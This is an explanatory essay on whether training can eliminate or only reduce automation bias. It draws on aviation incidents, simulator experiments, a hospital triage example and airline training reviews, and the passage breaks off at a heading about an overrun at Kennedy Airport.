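# Can Training Eliminate Automation Bias, or Only Reduce It?

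## What automation bias is, and what eliminating it would mean

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The aid may be any system that alerts, sorts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, such as a collision warning in a cockpit, a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, or a satellite navigator in a car. The person who uses or supervises the aid is called the operator. Following the aid usually does no harm, because most aids are right most of the time. Harm occurs when the aid is wrong and the operator, who could have found the error, either doesn't check or checks and believes the aid anyway.

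In the abstract of their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is discouraging for airlines, hospitals and armed forces, whose obvious remedy is to train people to check. The two researchers found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They made a narrower claim about complacency, a related monitoring problem, which they said operators cannot overcome "with simple practice".

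Whether the claim about training is true depends partly on the experiments behind it, which covered practice, briefings and reminders to check, and partly on what "prevented" means. A course that halves the number of errors has not prevented them, but hospitals would still find it useful.

### Two errors and their opposite

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides the mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, the operator fails to act on a problem because the aid did not signal it, as when someone misses an appointment because the phone gave no reminder. In a commission error, the operator follows the aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows GPS directions past a "road closed" sign.

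Cockpit examples of both are older than the terms. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a flight on which the device that levels the aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned. The pilots did not notice, and the aircraft sank well below the altitude they wanted. In another example, a DC-9 was taking off from Denver when, at about 150 knots, as the nose was due to lift, the control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall. Airspeed and pitch readings were normal, but the crew believed the warning, abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft was severely damaged and some passengers were injured.

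Whole organisations can also make commission errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and so accepted the unlikely idea that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

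Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried out the company's Autopilot in 2016, grew comfortable and drove past motorway exits while busy with emails and calls. Complacency describes how the operator behaves, and it can lead to an omission error if the system fails. The boundary between complacency and automation bias is not sharp. Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention, and Kahn and colleagues include lowered vigilance in automation bias itself. "Over-reliance" can refer to both when the difference does not matter.

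Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right. Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it. In the Denver cockpit, the airspeed and pitch instruments provided that information.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an aid's advice when it is right. Wiener and Curry describe an approach in which the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to hit terrain or are descending dangerously, went off three times. The captain carried on, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast and overran the far end. The accident investigators blamed his complete lack of awareness of speed and descent rate, so he may have failed to take the alerts in rather than decided to reject them. Distrust is clearer in a pilot's account of the same kind of system, reprinted in *NASA Aviation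 Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). The pilot wrote that a few malfunctions are enough to create "a very real doubt in the pilot's mind".

Aversion matters to course designers because training that teaches only suspicion would reduce automation-bias errors but push people to ignore good warnings. Wiener and Curry credit the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in terrain-strike accidents after Congress mandated it in 1974, even though pilots often denounced its false alarms.

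### From incident code to experiments

The pilot's account came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began collecting confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in April 1976. Billings and colleagues, who ran it, already suspected that growing automation had brought human problems whose seriousness nobody fully understood. The manual their analysts used to sort the reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Prinzel, 2002, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*).

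Airlines also encountered the problem, and at least one responded with more training. Wiener and Curry print a letter from a flight training manager about good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When they moved back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they showed what the manager called "inactivity or complacency". The airline doubled their en route training time.

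In a 1981 seminar paper, Earl Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. He defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion" and, as Prinzel recounts, proposed that researchers study it so that they could develop countermeasures. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, attributes to the same paper another definition, in which experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency. If that is right, some training increases complacency. According to the *Complacency* entry in SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference work, critics still object that the term has no precise definition and gives only an illusion of explaining accidents.

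Experiments on complacency followed from the late 1980s. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka gave automation bias its standard definition, describing it as the use of automated cues as a shortcut that replaces vigilant information seeking and processing. This behavior was easier to test than a state of mind, because an experimenter can make an aid fail on chosen cases, leave the correct information in plain view, and count how many people make errors.

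### AI triage

The same count can be made for AI triage, in which an AI system ranks or sorts cases by urgency, risk or threat so that people know which to handle first. In a hospital, software may analyse head scans as they arrive and move those with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. If the radiologist misses a bleed because the software left that scan at the bottom, that is an omission error. In a military headquarters, software may rank objects detected by radar and drones by how threatening they appear, and officers start with the highest. An officer who treats a civilian lorry as hostile because of its rank, despite footage on the next screen showing that it is civilian, has made a commission error.

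Armed forces have seen both over-reliance on automation and its opposite in older systems. Kahn and colleagues use the US Army's Patriot missile system as their example of commission errors, and the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as an example of harm from a bias against automation.

### Three yardsticks for "eliminated"

One of Skitka's experiments shows how much the scoring method matters. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Over eight trials, 100 events called for a response. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenter told them the aid was fallible but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

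Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 to 82% when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives.

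Suppose a training course now improves these figures. Whether it has eliminated automation bias depends on which of three yardsticks one holds it against.

The strictest yardstick is the zero-error yardstick, which requires that people make no omission or commission errors. It is simple to apply, and it is what a patient or a passenger might hope for, but few people in aviation expect to meet it. According to the ASRS newsletter, immunity from complacency "simply does not exist". Under this yardstick, "reduced" means that people make fewer errors but still make some.

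The unaided yardstick is less strict, requiring only that people miss no more problems with the aid than they would without it. This is fairer because people also overlook things without an aid, and those lapses are not automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, the students without the aid provide the baseline, and the excess is 2.44 minus 0.18, or 2.26 missed events out of six. Automation bias is "reduced" if this excess shrinks.

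Over all 100 events, the aid was a net gain, which is a reason to have it. But the bias shows up only on the cases the aid gets wrong, so the comparison has to be made on those cases. Skitka points out that commission errors have no direct baseline, because people without an aid can't follow its wrong advice.

A third standard, the justified-checking yardstick, looks at conduct instead of results: as much verification as the stakes and the aid's error rate justify. A check is worth making when

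chance that the aid is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose an aid errs once in 1,000 cases and a check always exposes the error. If an error costs $50, a check saves 5 cents on average, so spending a dollar's worth of time on it is wasteful. If an error costs $1 million, the same check saves $1,000. By this standard, an operator who checks as much as is justified will still miss some errors, and those misses do not count as bias. "Reduced" means that the operator's checking moves closer to the justified amount, whether it was too little or too much before.

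The Denver take-off fails the zero-error standard but probably meets the justified-checking one. The crew followed a false warning even though their instruments read normal, which is a commission error. But they had only a split second to decide, and ignoring the warning meant taking off in a plane that might not fly. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as genuine, although both pilots had encountered false stall warnings on take-off before. If so, further checking was not justified, and retraining the crew to check more would have been a mistake.

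### How one course can pass and fail

An invented case illustrates the same point about training. A hospital's triage software reads 1,000 head scans a month, of which 100 show a bleed. It flags 90 of the bleeds, misses 10 and raises no false alarms. Radiologists look at every scan. Without the software, they miss one bleed in ten. With it, they confirm all 90 flagged bleeds but only skim the 910 unflagged scans. The hospital tries two training courses. One teaches the radiologists to read every unflagged scan in full, which takes four extra minutes per scan. The other teaches them to do this only for the 150 patients on blood thinners, where the software errs most.

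| | Bleeds missed among the 10 the software does not flag | Bleeds missed among all 100 | Reading time added by the course, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 1 | 10 | – |
| Software, no training | 6 | 6 | – |
| Software, full-reading course | 1 | 1 | 61 hours |
| Software, blood-thinner course | 3 | 3 | 10 hours |

Neither course meets the zero-error standard. After the full-reading course, the radiologists miss one of the ten unflagged bleeds, just as they would without the software, so that course meets the unaided standard. After the blood-thinner course they miss three, so it does not.

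The justified-checking yardstick can reverse that order. Radiologists who take the blood-thinner course find three more bleeds in 10 extra hours of reading, a little over three hours each. Reading the other 760 unflagged scans, as the full-reading course teaches, takes another 51 hours and finds two more, at about 25 hours each. Suppose the hospital is short of radiologists, so that each hour spent here is taken from other patients and finding a bleed justifies at most 15 hours of reading. Then the blood-thinner course produces the right amount of checking, and the full-reading course produces 51 hours too much. Untrained radiologists were only 10 hours short, so by this yardstick the full-reading course leaves them further from the right amount than they were before. A hospital with radiologists to spare, or one that puts a higher value on finding each bleed, would reach the opposite verdict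 from the same table.

The strength of Parasuraman and Manzey's "cannot be prevented" claim also depends on what counts as elimination. If it means zero errors, the claim is close to a truism, since radiologists miss bleeds even without software. The claim is substantial if elimination means matching unaided performance, and an experiment could contradict it by showing that trained people with a faulty aid miss no more than people who never had one.

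## How attention moves away from a reliable aid

Whether training could meet that standard depends on how the bias arises in people without such training. Suppose a pilot has an automatic system that lights a red lamp and corrects the fault whenever an engine gauge drifts out of range. For the first few minutes the pilot watches the gauges too, and sees the system correct every drift. The pilot comes to trust the system, that is, to expect it to keep working. Checking the gauges now seems unlikely to reveal anything, while the flying and the fuel always need attention, so the pilot checks less often. Then the system fails to detect a drift. The lamp stays off, the pilot is busy with the fuel, and the gauge stays out of range.

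Until then, the pilot's reliance on the aid is reasonable, because aids like this do help, as Skitka's did overall. But the aid's silence looks the same whether all is well or it has missed something. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored three automated displays. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least draw the operator's eye to the right place.

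### Three tasks at once

The best-known demonstration of the whole sequence is an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple computer flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and watched a set of gauges for malfunctions. Automation did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

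*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key.

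Half of the 24 participants used automation whose reliability stayed constant. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the others it caught nine (about 56%). The remaining 12 participants used automation that switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, and those whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, participants detected nearly all the failures in both conditions. People could therefore see the failures, but they missed most of them when they had other tasks to do and the automation's reliability was constant.

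This kind of complacency can develop within minutes. In the Navy report, the two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. In the 1993 paper, constant automation became substantially worse at about 20 minutes.

More surprisingly, the level of reliability made no difference. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block monitored it no better than people whose automation missed two, though they can hardly have thought highly of a system that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed attitude to a device on first meeting it and similar encounters reinforce that attitude. On this account, people with automation of constant reliability decided early how much watching it needed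 and never reconsidered, while changes in reliability kept the others from settling. So the trust in the pilot's story can be a settled expectation of how the aid will behave, without a high opinion of it.

The instructions may have lowered the detection rates. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, though they added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were told to focus elsewhere. But both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups.

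It is also unclear how people with constant automation used the attention they took away from it. If they had spent it on the joystick and the pumps, they should have done those tasks better than participants with variable automation. They did not do measurably better, even though the variable group caught more than twice as many failures. Skitka's aid did not improve students' joystick tracking either.

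Another experiment in the Navy report, however, found that attention moves to the remaining tasks. When the computer took over the gauges or the fuel, people tracked the target more accurately, and when it took over the tracking or the fuel, they monitored the gauges better, although the benefit shrank with practice. The attention that people withdraw from an aid probably goes partly to useful work and is partly lost. This is mildly encouraging for training because it suggests that operators with a little spare attention can monitor an aid better without neglecting everything else.

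### Rarer failures, and an experiment that found almost nothing

Automation that failed twice every ten minutes would be unacceptable in a real cockpit. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to working conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. Participants who also had the joystick and fuel tasks were less likely to detect the failure than those who only watched the gauges, and they missed it more often late in the session than early. The effect therefore does not depend on frequent failures. If anything, a single failure is harder to detect, because the operator has had no earlier failure as a warning.

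An older experiment seems to contradict both of these. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each with a small block of figures beside it, moved along two flight paths. The students had to compare the figures repeatedly to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. For half of the students, an aid announced such pairs, but it missed two that were on course to conflict, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

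Students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without an aid detected 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected students with the aid to grow dependent on it and miss more conflicts, especially late in the session. Compared with the unaided students, the aided students showed almost no bias for training to remove.

The aid did slow people down at first:

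| | Average time to detect the first missed conflict | Average time to detect the last missed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The gap closed because the students without the aid became almost ten seconds slower, probably from fatigue. The times of the students with the aid barely changed, so the closing gap is not evidence that the first failure taught them to be careful.

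Thackray and Touchstone suggested that motivation had prevented complacency. They had told the students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of the job, and in their experience students took these simulations seriously. But a good briefing may not be enough training. The participants in the 1993 experiment also knew that they had to catch what the automation missed, yet those with constant automation and other tasks to do still missed most of its failures.

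A likelier cause is that the radar was the students' only job. In the 1993 experiment, people also performed well when they had only the gauges to watch. The radar task gave the students another reason to keep reading the figures. Three Xs occasionally replaced an aircraft's altitude, and the aid did not flag this, so even students who relied on it completely for conflicts had to keep scanning the same blocks. They spotted the Xs as quickly as the other group did.

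Thackray and Touchstone warned against applying the result to future control rooms in which the automation almost never fails. The result is more lastingly useful as a warning about tests of training. If trainees have nothing to do but watch the aid, they may do well whether or not the course taught them anything.

### Looking without noticing

So far, attention has been inferred from missed failures. Eye tracking measures it more directly. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eye movements of experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers working with and without an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance as long as it worked. When it failed to predict a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when working without the aid. Those who missed the conflict had looked at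 the radar less often with the aid than without it.

These people watched radar for a living, so skill at the underlying task did not protect them. Their eye movements also suggest an easy remedy, which is to put the information where the operator is already looking. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the joystick display, directly in view of anyone following the target, but people still monitored the automated gauges poorly.

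A driver can look down a road, miss an approaching motorcycle because their mind is on something else, and pull out in front of it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Similarly, an operator can look straight at a gauge without verifying it, which requires comparing the reading with what it should be.

In the 2019 study of three displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, participants spread their attention about equally across them and detected failures at much the same rate on each. This also complicates the idea that people simply look away from whatever they trust. The worst display erred six times as often as the best, so an operator who checked in proportion to the risk would have watched it far more closely. Either the participants had not learned the difference or they did not act on it. A high workload did make detection worse.

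Both results limit what a course can achieve by teaching a scanning routine, in which the operator looks at each instrument in turn. Such a course could have helped the controllers who rarely looked at the radar, but it would do less for the people in Duley's experiment, who already had the gauges in front of their eyes.

### Doubting the aid and relying on it anyway

An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 is the best evidence against the idea that operators neglect an aid because they think too highly of it. If that idea were right, training would only need to cover how often the aid fails.

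Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, against 3% for those without it, and followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. Airline pilots make both errors too. The students relied on the aid too much even though, as a group, they underestimated its reliability. All of them remembered that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Only three of 40 said that the aid was completely reliable, and even those three gave a failure rate above zero when asked how often it failed.

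A course that corrected the students' beliefs would have had to tell them that the aid was more reliable than they thought. If beliefs about reliability controlled how much people check, they would then have checked even less.

Part of the explanation is that people estimate reliability as an average but decide whether to check one event at a time. A student who believes that the aid is right four times out of five still expects each announcement to be right. Similarly, most people know that smoke alarms sometimes fail, but they do not regularly check the house for smoke themselves. Checking was much easier in Skitka's task, since the accurate gauges were on the same screen, but the student had to keep deciding to check while also following a target.

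Skitka did find, though, that students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors. The correlations were −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. However, the students answered the questionnaire about the aid after the trials, and someone who catches more wrong directives will naturally report more of them, so good checking may have produced the low opinion of the aid.

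Another belief was more closely related to the errors. Some students agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the route points. The more they agreed, the more errors they made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This belief statistically accounts for about 44% of the variation in commission errors, compared with about 19% for the estimate of wrong directives. The same doubt about cause and effect applies. Still, the result suggests that trainers should pay at least as much attention to who operators think is responsible for checking as to how accurate they think the aid is.

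The students with the aid do not seem to have felt that they were trying less hard, either. They missed far more of the unannounced events than the students without it, but rated the task no easier and reported just as much effort. An instructor who tells such people to try harder is asking them to correct a problem they haven't noticed.

Information about an aid can still be useful. Correcting an operator's false belief that the aid is perfect may help. Knowing where the aid fails should help more than knowing how often, because the operator then knows which cases to check. In the invented hospital, radiologists who learn that the software errs most with patients on blood thinners can check those patients' scans more carefully, whereas learning that it misses one bleed in ten would not help them choose which scans to check. But training that changes only what operators believe does not change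 the competition for their attention.

### The 2010 model and its two loops

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combined these findings into an integrated model of complacency and automation bias. The model starts with a person's "complacency potential", a readiness to watch an aid less than it needs. This depends on the person, including their attitude to technology, on the aid, especially how reliable and consistent it is, and on the circumstances, especially how much other work there is.

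A high complacency potential can cause harm only indirectly, by making the operator attend selectively. The operator either looks at less of the underlying information or looks at it without taking it in. This has no visible consequence while the aid is right, but when the aid is wrong, the same lapse can produce an omission or a commission error. This is why the two researchers saw complacency and automation bias as overlapping.

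The operator's experience with the aid then affects later checking through two feedback loops. In the first, uneventful use raises the complacency potential. The operator skips a check, nothing goes wrong, and the operator has saved some effort. After many such experiences skipping becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness. In the second loop, the operator experiences a failure of the aid, trusts it less, and goes back to checking, which lowers the complacency potential.

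Every case the aid gets right can make the operator more careless, but a failure can restore care only if the operator finds out about it. In the experiments, participants often had no way to find out. When a participant in the Navy report missed a malfunction, the pointer went back to normal after ten seconds and no message appeared. Thackray and Touchstone's radar display also restored the old figures if a student had not responded within 90 seconds. Outside the laboratory, the consequences of a missed failure may appear weeks later or to someone else.

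Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and an operator at first notices every error. The operator then gets one reminder per 1,000 cases that the aid can fail. If attention slips until the operator notices only a third of the errors, about the rate in the constant-reliability group, the reminders come once in 3,000 cases. With fewer reminders, the operator checks even less and misses more errors.

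Even repeated failures may not undo the effect at once. For the last 20 minutes of the Navy experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched the automation off, so participants had to find every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with constant automation improved, but they did not reach the level of those who had worked with variable automation.

The 2010 model is a framework for organising evidence and doesn't predict how many failures would offset a given number of uneventful hours. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* states that experiments had given a good understanding of when complacency occurs, but that strong psychological theory had been lacking. It offers a computational model of human performance under automation to fill the gap.

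Even without numbers, the two loops could explain why a lecture on over-reliance might wear off. The operator hears it once, then returns to an aid that is right nearly every time and starts to form the habit of skipping checks again. To use the other loop, an instructor has to let the aid fail during training and then show trainees the failures they missed.

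## Errors by professional pilots in simulators and accidents

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had first used the aid that day. Airline pilots train for years, take regular simulator tests and may die if they trust a faulty instrument. If long training and experience protect anyone from automation bias, they should protect pilots. There is already some reason to doubt that they do, because the air traffic controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study overlooked conflicts that their aid had missed.

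### Shutting down the wrong engine

In an early test, Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two computerised checklists with a paper one, using twelve crews from a major airline in a NASA flight simulator. One computerised version required the crew to confirm each completed item, while the other detected completed items and marked them automatically.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared how crews using self-marking and paper checklists handled an engine problem. The self-marking checklist advised shutting down one engine, although the instruments showed that it was recovering and the other engine was in worse condition. Of the crews using the self-marking checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper.

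These percentages probably represent very few crews. The matching checklists suggest that the data come from the twelve crews of the 1991 simulation. If so, about four crews used each checklist, and the result is three wrong shutdowns in the electronic group against one in the other. Even if the type of checklist made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four wrong shutdowns in the electronic group about a quarter of the time.

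The researchers also compared crews who read the steps from a checklist with crews who performed them from memory. They concluded that working from memory discourages crews from gathering information, and so does a checklist that shows a system's state in place of the system's own instruments. This complicates training, because much of flight instruction consists of drilling procedures until pilots know them by heart.

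### A fire message with no fire

*Automation Bias*, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, reports the best-known experiment with pilots. The participants were pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and each flew the simulator alone. The automation failed several times without triggering an alert, while other displays showed the correct information. The pilots missed these failures up to 55% of the time.

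Pilots in this research were more likely to notice the aircraft failing to level off at its assigned altitude than an error in a radio call during the cruise, according to *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. By the standard of justified checking, this is partly to their credit, because an altitude error is far more dangerous. An error rate that counts both kinds of failure equally makes the pilots' checking look worse than it was.

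The engine shutdowns are harder to excuse. A message on the screen announced a fire, but no other sign of a fire appeared, and every pilot shut down the engine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of this line of research, reports that the experimenters had reminded pilots of five other fire indicators, and that virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. Wood reports that 19 out of 20 experienced crews did so, a figure that probably comes from the researchers' later experiment with two-pilot crews.

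In questionnaires, the same pilots said that a message alone would not justify a shutdown. The Denver crew may have had no better choice than to believe their stall warning, but the simulator pilots broke a rule they already knew and agreed with, so teaching it to them would not have helped.

Many of the pilots seem to have believed that they had checked the other indicators. Asked afterwards what they had seen, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign of fire that had not been there. An instructor who tells such pilots to check is asking for something they think they already do. A recording of the flight might convince them that they don't. Investigators who interview crews after an accident face the same difficulty, because a pilot may sincerely describe a check that never took place.

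Wood adds that crews who had wrongly decided to shut down an engine then carefully verified that it was the one named in the message. That check is part of the shutdown procedure, which pilots rehearse many times. Their training had taught them to shut an engine down safely but had given them much less practice in deciding whether there was a fire.

The simulator setting may account for some of the shutdowns. Pilots spend much of their simulator time on emergencies, so they may have taken a fire message as a cue to demonstrate the fire drill, when on an ordinary flight they might have hesitated. But expecting trouble should also have made them better at noticing the automation's silent failures, and they missed many of those. The simulator setting also does not explain the false memories.

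### Accountability and flight experience

In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors. Mosier and colleagues tried to produce the opposite feeling in pilots by making some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

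The researchers found the link in the 1998 data only afterwards, when they looked for differences between pilots who did well and pilots who did badly. A conscientious pilot may check more and also describe themselves as accountable, without either causing the other. The failed manipulation is therefore more useful to an airline. An airline can easily tell pilots that they will have to answer for their decisions, but doing so in this experiment did not make them check more. If feeling accountable does matter, it probably develops over years of flying or is part of a pilot's personality, and an airline may find it easier to select for than to teach.

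The 1998 experiment is also said to have shown that pilots with more flying experience made more omission errors. This result is not mentioned in the paper's abstract and is too uncertain to rely on. It would fit the first feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which each uneventful flight makes the next check seem less necessary. But pilots with more hours are also older and may have learned to fly on different aircraft, and in a small group a few pilots could produce such a correlation by chance. The shutdowns are better evidence about the effect of experience, because every pilot in the experiment made that error, including the most experienced.

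Parasuraman and Manzey's review cites two further comparisons. In one of them, from 1998, Indramani Singh and colleagues tested pilots on the kind of joystick, fuel and gauge simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had given to non-pilots five years earlier. The pilots showed the same complacency effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation looks little like a cockpit. Pilots who have learned where to look in a Boeing may start with little advantage over non-pilots in the simulation.

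Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman dealt with that problem in 2001 by using an alerting system of a kind found in real airliners, which displays engine readings and warns the crew when one is abnormal. Their participants were private and other general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. These pilots were worse at detecting engine malfunctions with the system than without it. The false-fire test did not allow this comparison because, like any test of commission errors, it had no unaided baseline.

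### What airline training covered

Wood's review gives good reason to think that most professional pilot training, at least in Europe, did not deal with automation bias. The fact that pilots remain this vulnerable after years of training therefore does not show that no course could do better.

Wood interviewed training staff and examined the computer-based courses on the autopilot and flight management system of the Boeing 747-400 and the Airbus A340. The courses explained what each system could do and covered normal operation and hardware failures, such as the loss of the autopilot, for which the aircraft shows a warning and the manufacturer supplies a checklist. They spent little or no time on how people misjudge automation or how to manage it in realistic conditions. Instructors often told trainees "Don't worry about that, you will pick that up on the line", meaning on passenger flights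 under a training captain. But nobody deliberately degrades an aircraft's automation with passengers on board, and training captains told Wood that they could seldom show trainees an anomaly unless one happened to occur.

Trainees therefore practised responding to failures that triggered a warning, but not recognising a failure from its symptoms, such as the effects of a mistyped entry or an error in the navigation database. Wood thought that accidents involved failures of recognition often enough to justify practising this skill.

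Wood also cites a 1998 survey by Australia's air safety investigators, which found that pilots could transfer some of their responsibility for safety to the automation and that airlines' training and checking did not generally address this.

The simulator experiments therefore show that conventional professional training and long experience do not protect pilots from automation bias. They provide much less evidence about training designed to prevent it. Wood mentions one project that came closer to this, a European project called ESSAI that reported in 2003. Pilots watched a DVD, did a classroom exercise and flew two demanding simulated flights, each followed by a debriefing. They improved their skills in situation awareness, which means keeping track of what the aircraft is doing and what will happen next. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many of an aid's errors those pilots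 would have caught.

### Habits that pilots develop for themselves

Some pilots learn to distrust automation without formal training. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Many described routines for staying alert, and many had developed these habits independently of their airline's training. Some said each change of automation mode aloud so that the other pilot would look too. One assumed on every flight that the autopilot would fail to level off at the right altitude, and another treated the automation as if it were a student pilot.

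Hand-flying was another of these habits. About 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, partly to keep up their skills and partly to stay involved. Bhana's explanation is that an experienced pilot can correct the aircraft's pitch almost without thinking, much as a driver stays in lane, but has to read and interpret what the automation displays. Several pilots said they switched the autopilot off when programming became too much work. On this account, watching the automation is more demanding than flying by hand, and a busy pilot is tempted to stop watching and assume that all is well.

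These are self-reports, and people tend to report their good habits. One respondent, a captain with 36 years on jets whose job included checking other pilots, wrote that most of them did not back up the automation with raw data (readings taken directly from the instruments).

Observers in the cockpit provide a better test. Berman and Dismukes (2010), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describe what they saw on ordinary flights at three airlines. All three required the pilot who was not flying to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. The call makes both pilots check that the aircraft is about to level off. The observers counted 137 late or missed calls. Some had a good reason, since climbs and descents are busy and something else may be more urgent.

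On another flight, the first officer forgot to set a system correctly. The crew then went through two more checklists that included verifying the settings on that panel, but both times they performed the check without verifying anything and missed the mistake. The article opens with a similar lapse that was fatal. On a Helios Airways flight from Larnaca in 2005, maintenance staff had left the cabin pressure selector on manual. The crew did not recognise that the aircraft was failing to pressurise, and both pilots succumbed to lack of oxygen as it climbed.

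### Teaching monitoring and manual flying

Regulators have since paid more attention to both skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, because continuous use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also published a bulletin on manual flight training that year. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management (AC 120-123) covers manual flying, management of automated systems and monitoring by the pilot who is not at the controls. It treats monitoring as a skill that airlines should teach and assess, whereas the courses Wood examined mostly left pilots to learn it through experience.

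Practice at hand-flying helps a pilot who knows that the automation has failed and has to take over. It does not necessarily help the pilot notice the failure, which requires monitoring. The air traffic controllers' skill at finding conflicts did not keep them looking at the radar when the aid was on. Hand-flying may keep a pilot more alert while the automation is off, as Bhana's respondents believed, but over-reliance occurs during the much longer periods when it is on.

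Encouraging pilots to disconnect the autopilot can also go wrong. In the UK incident reports that Wood read, crews whose aircraft sped up in turbulence switched the autopilot off completely and controlled their speed with pitch. The aircraft then left their assigned altitudes and risked conflict with other traffic. Wood thought that crews who understood the automation better could probably have left it on, which makes their response close to algorithm aversion.

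### An overrun at Kennedy Airport

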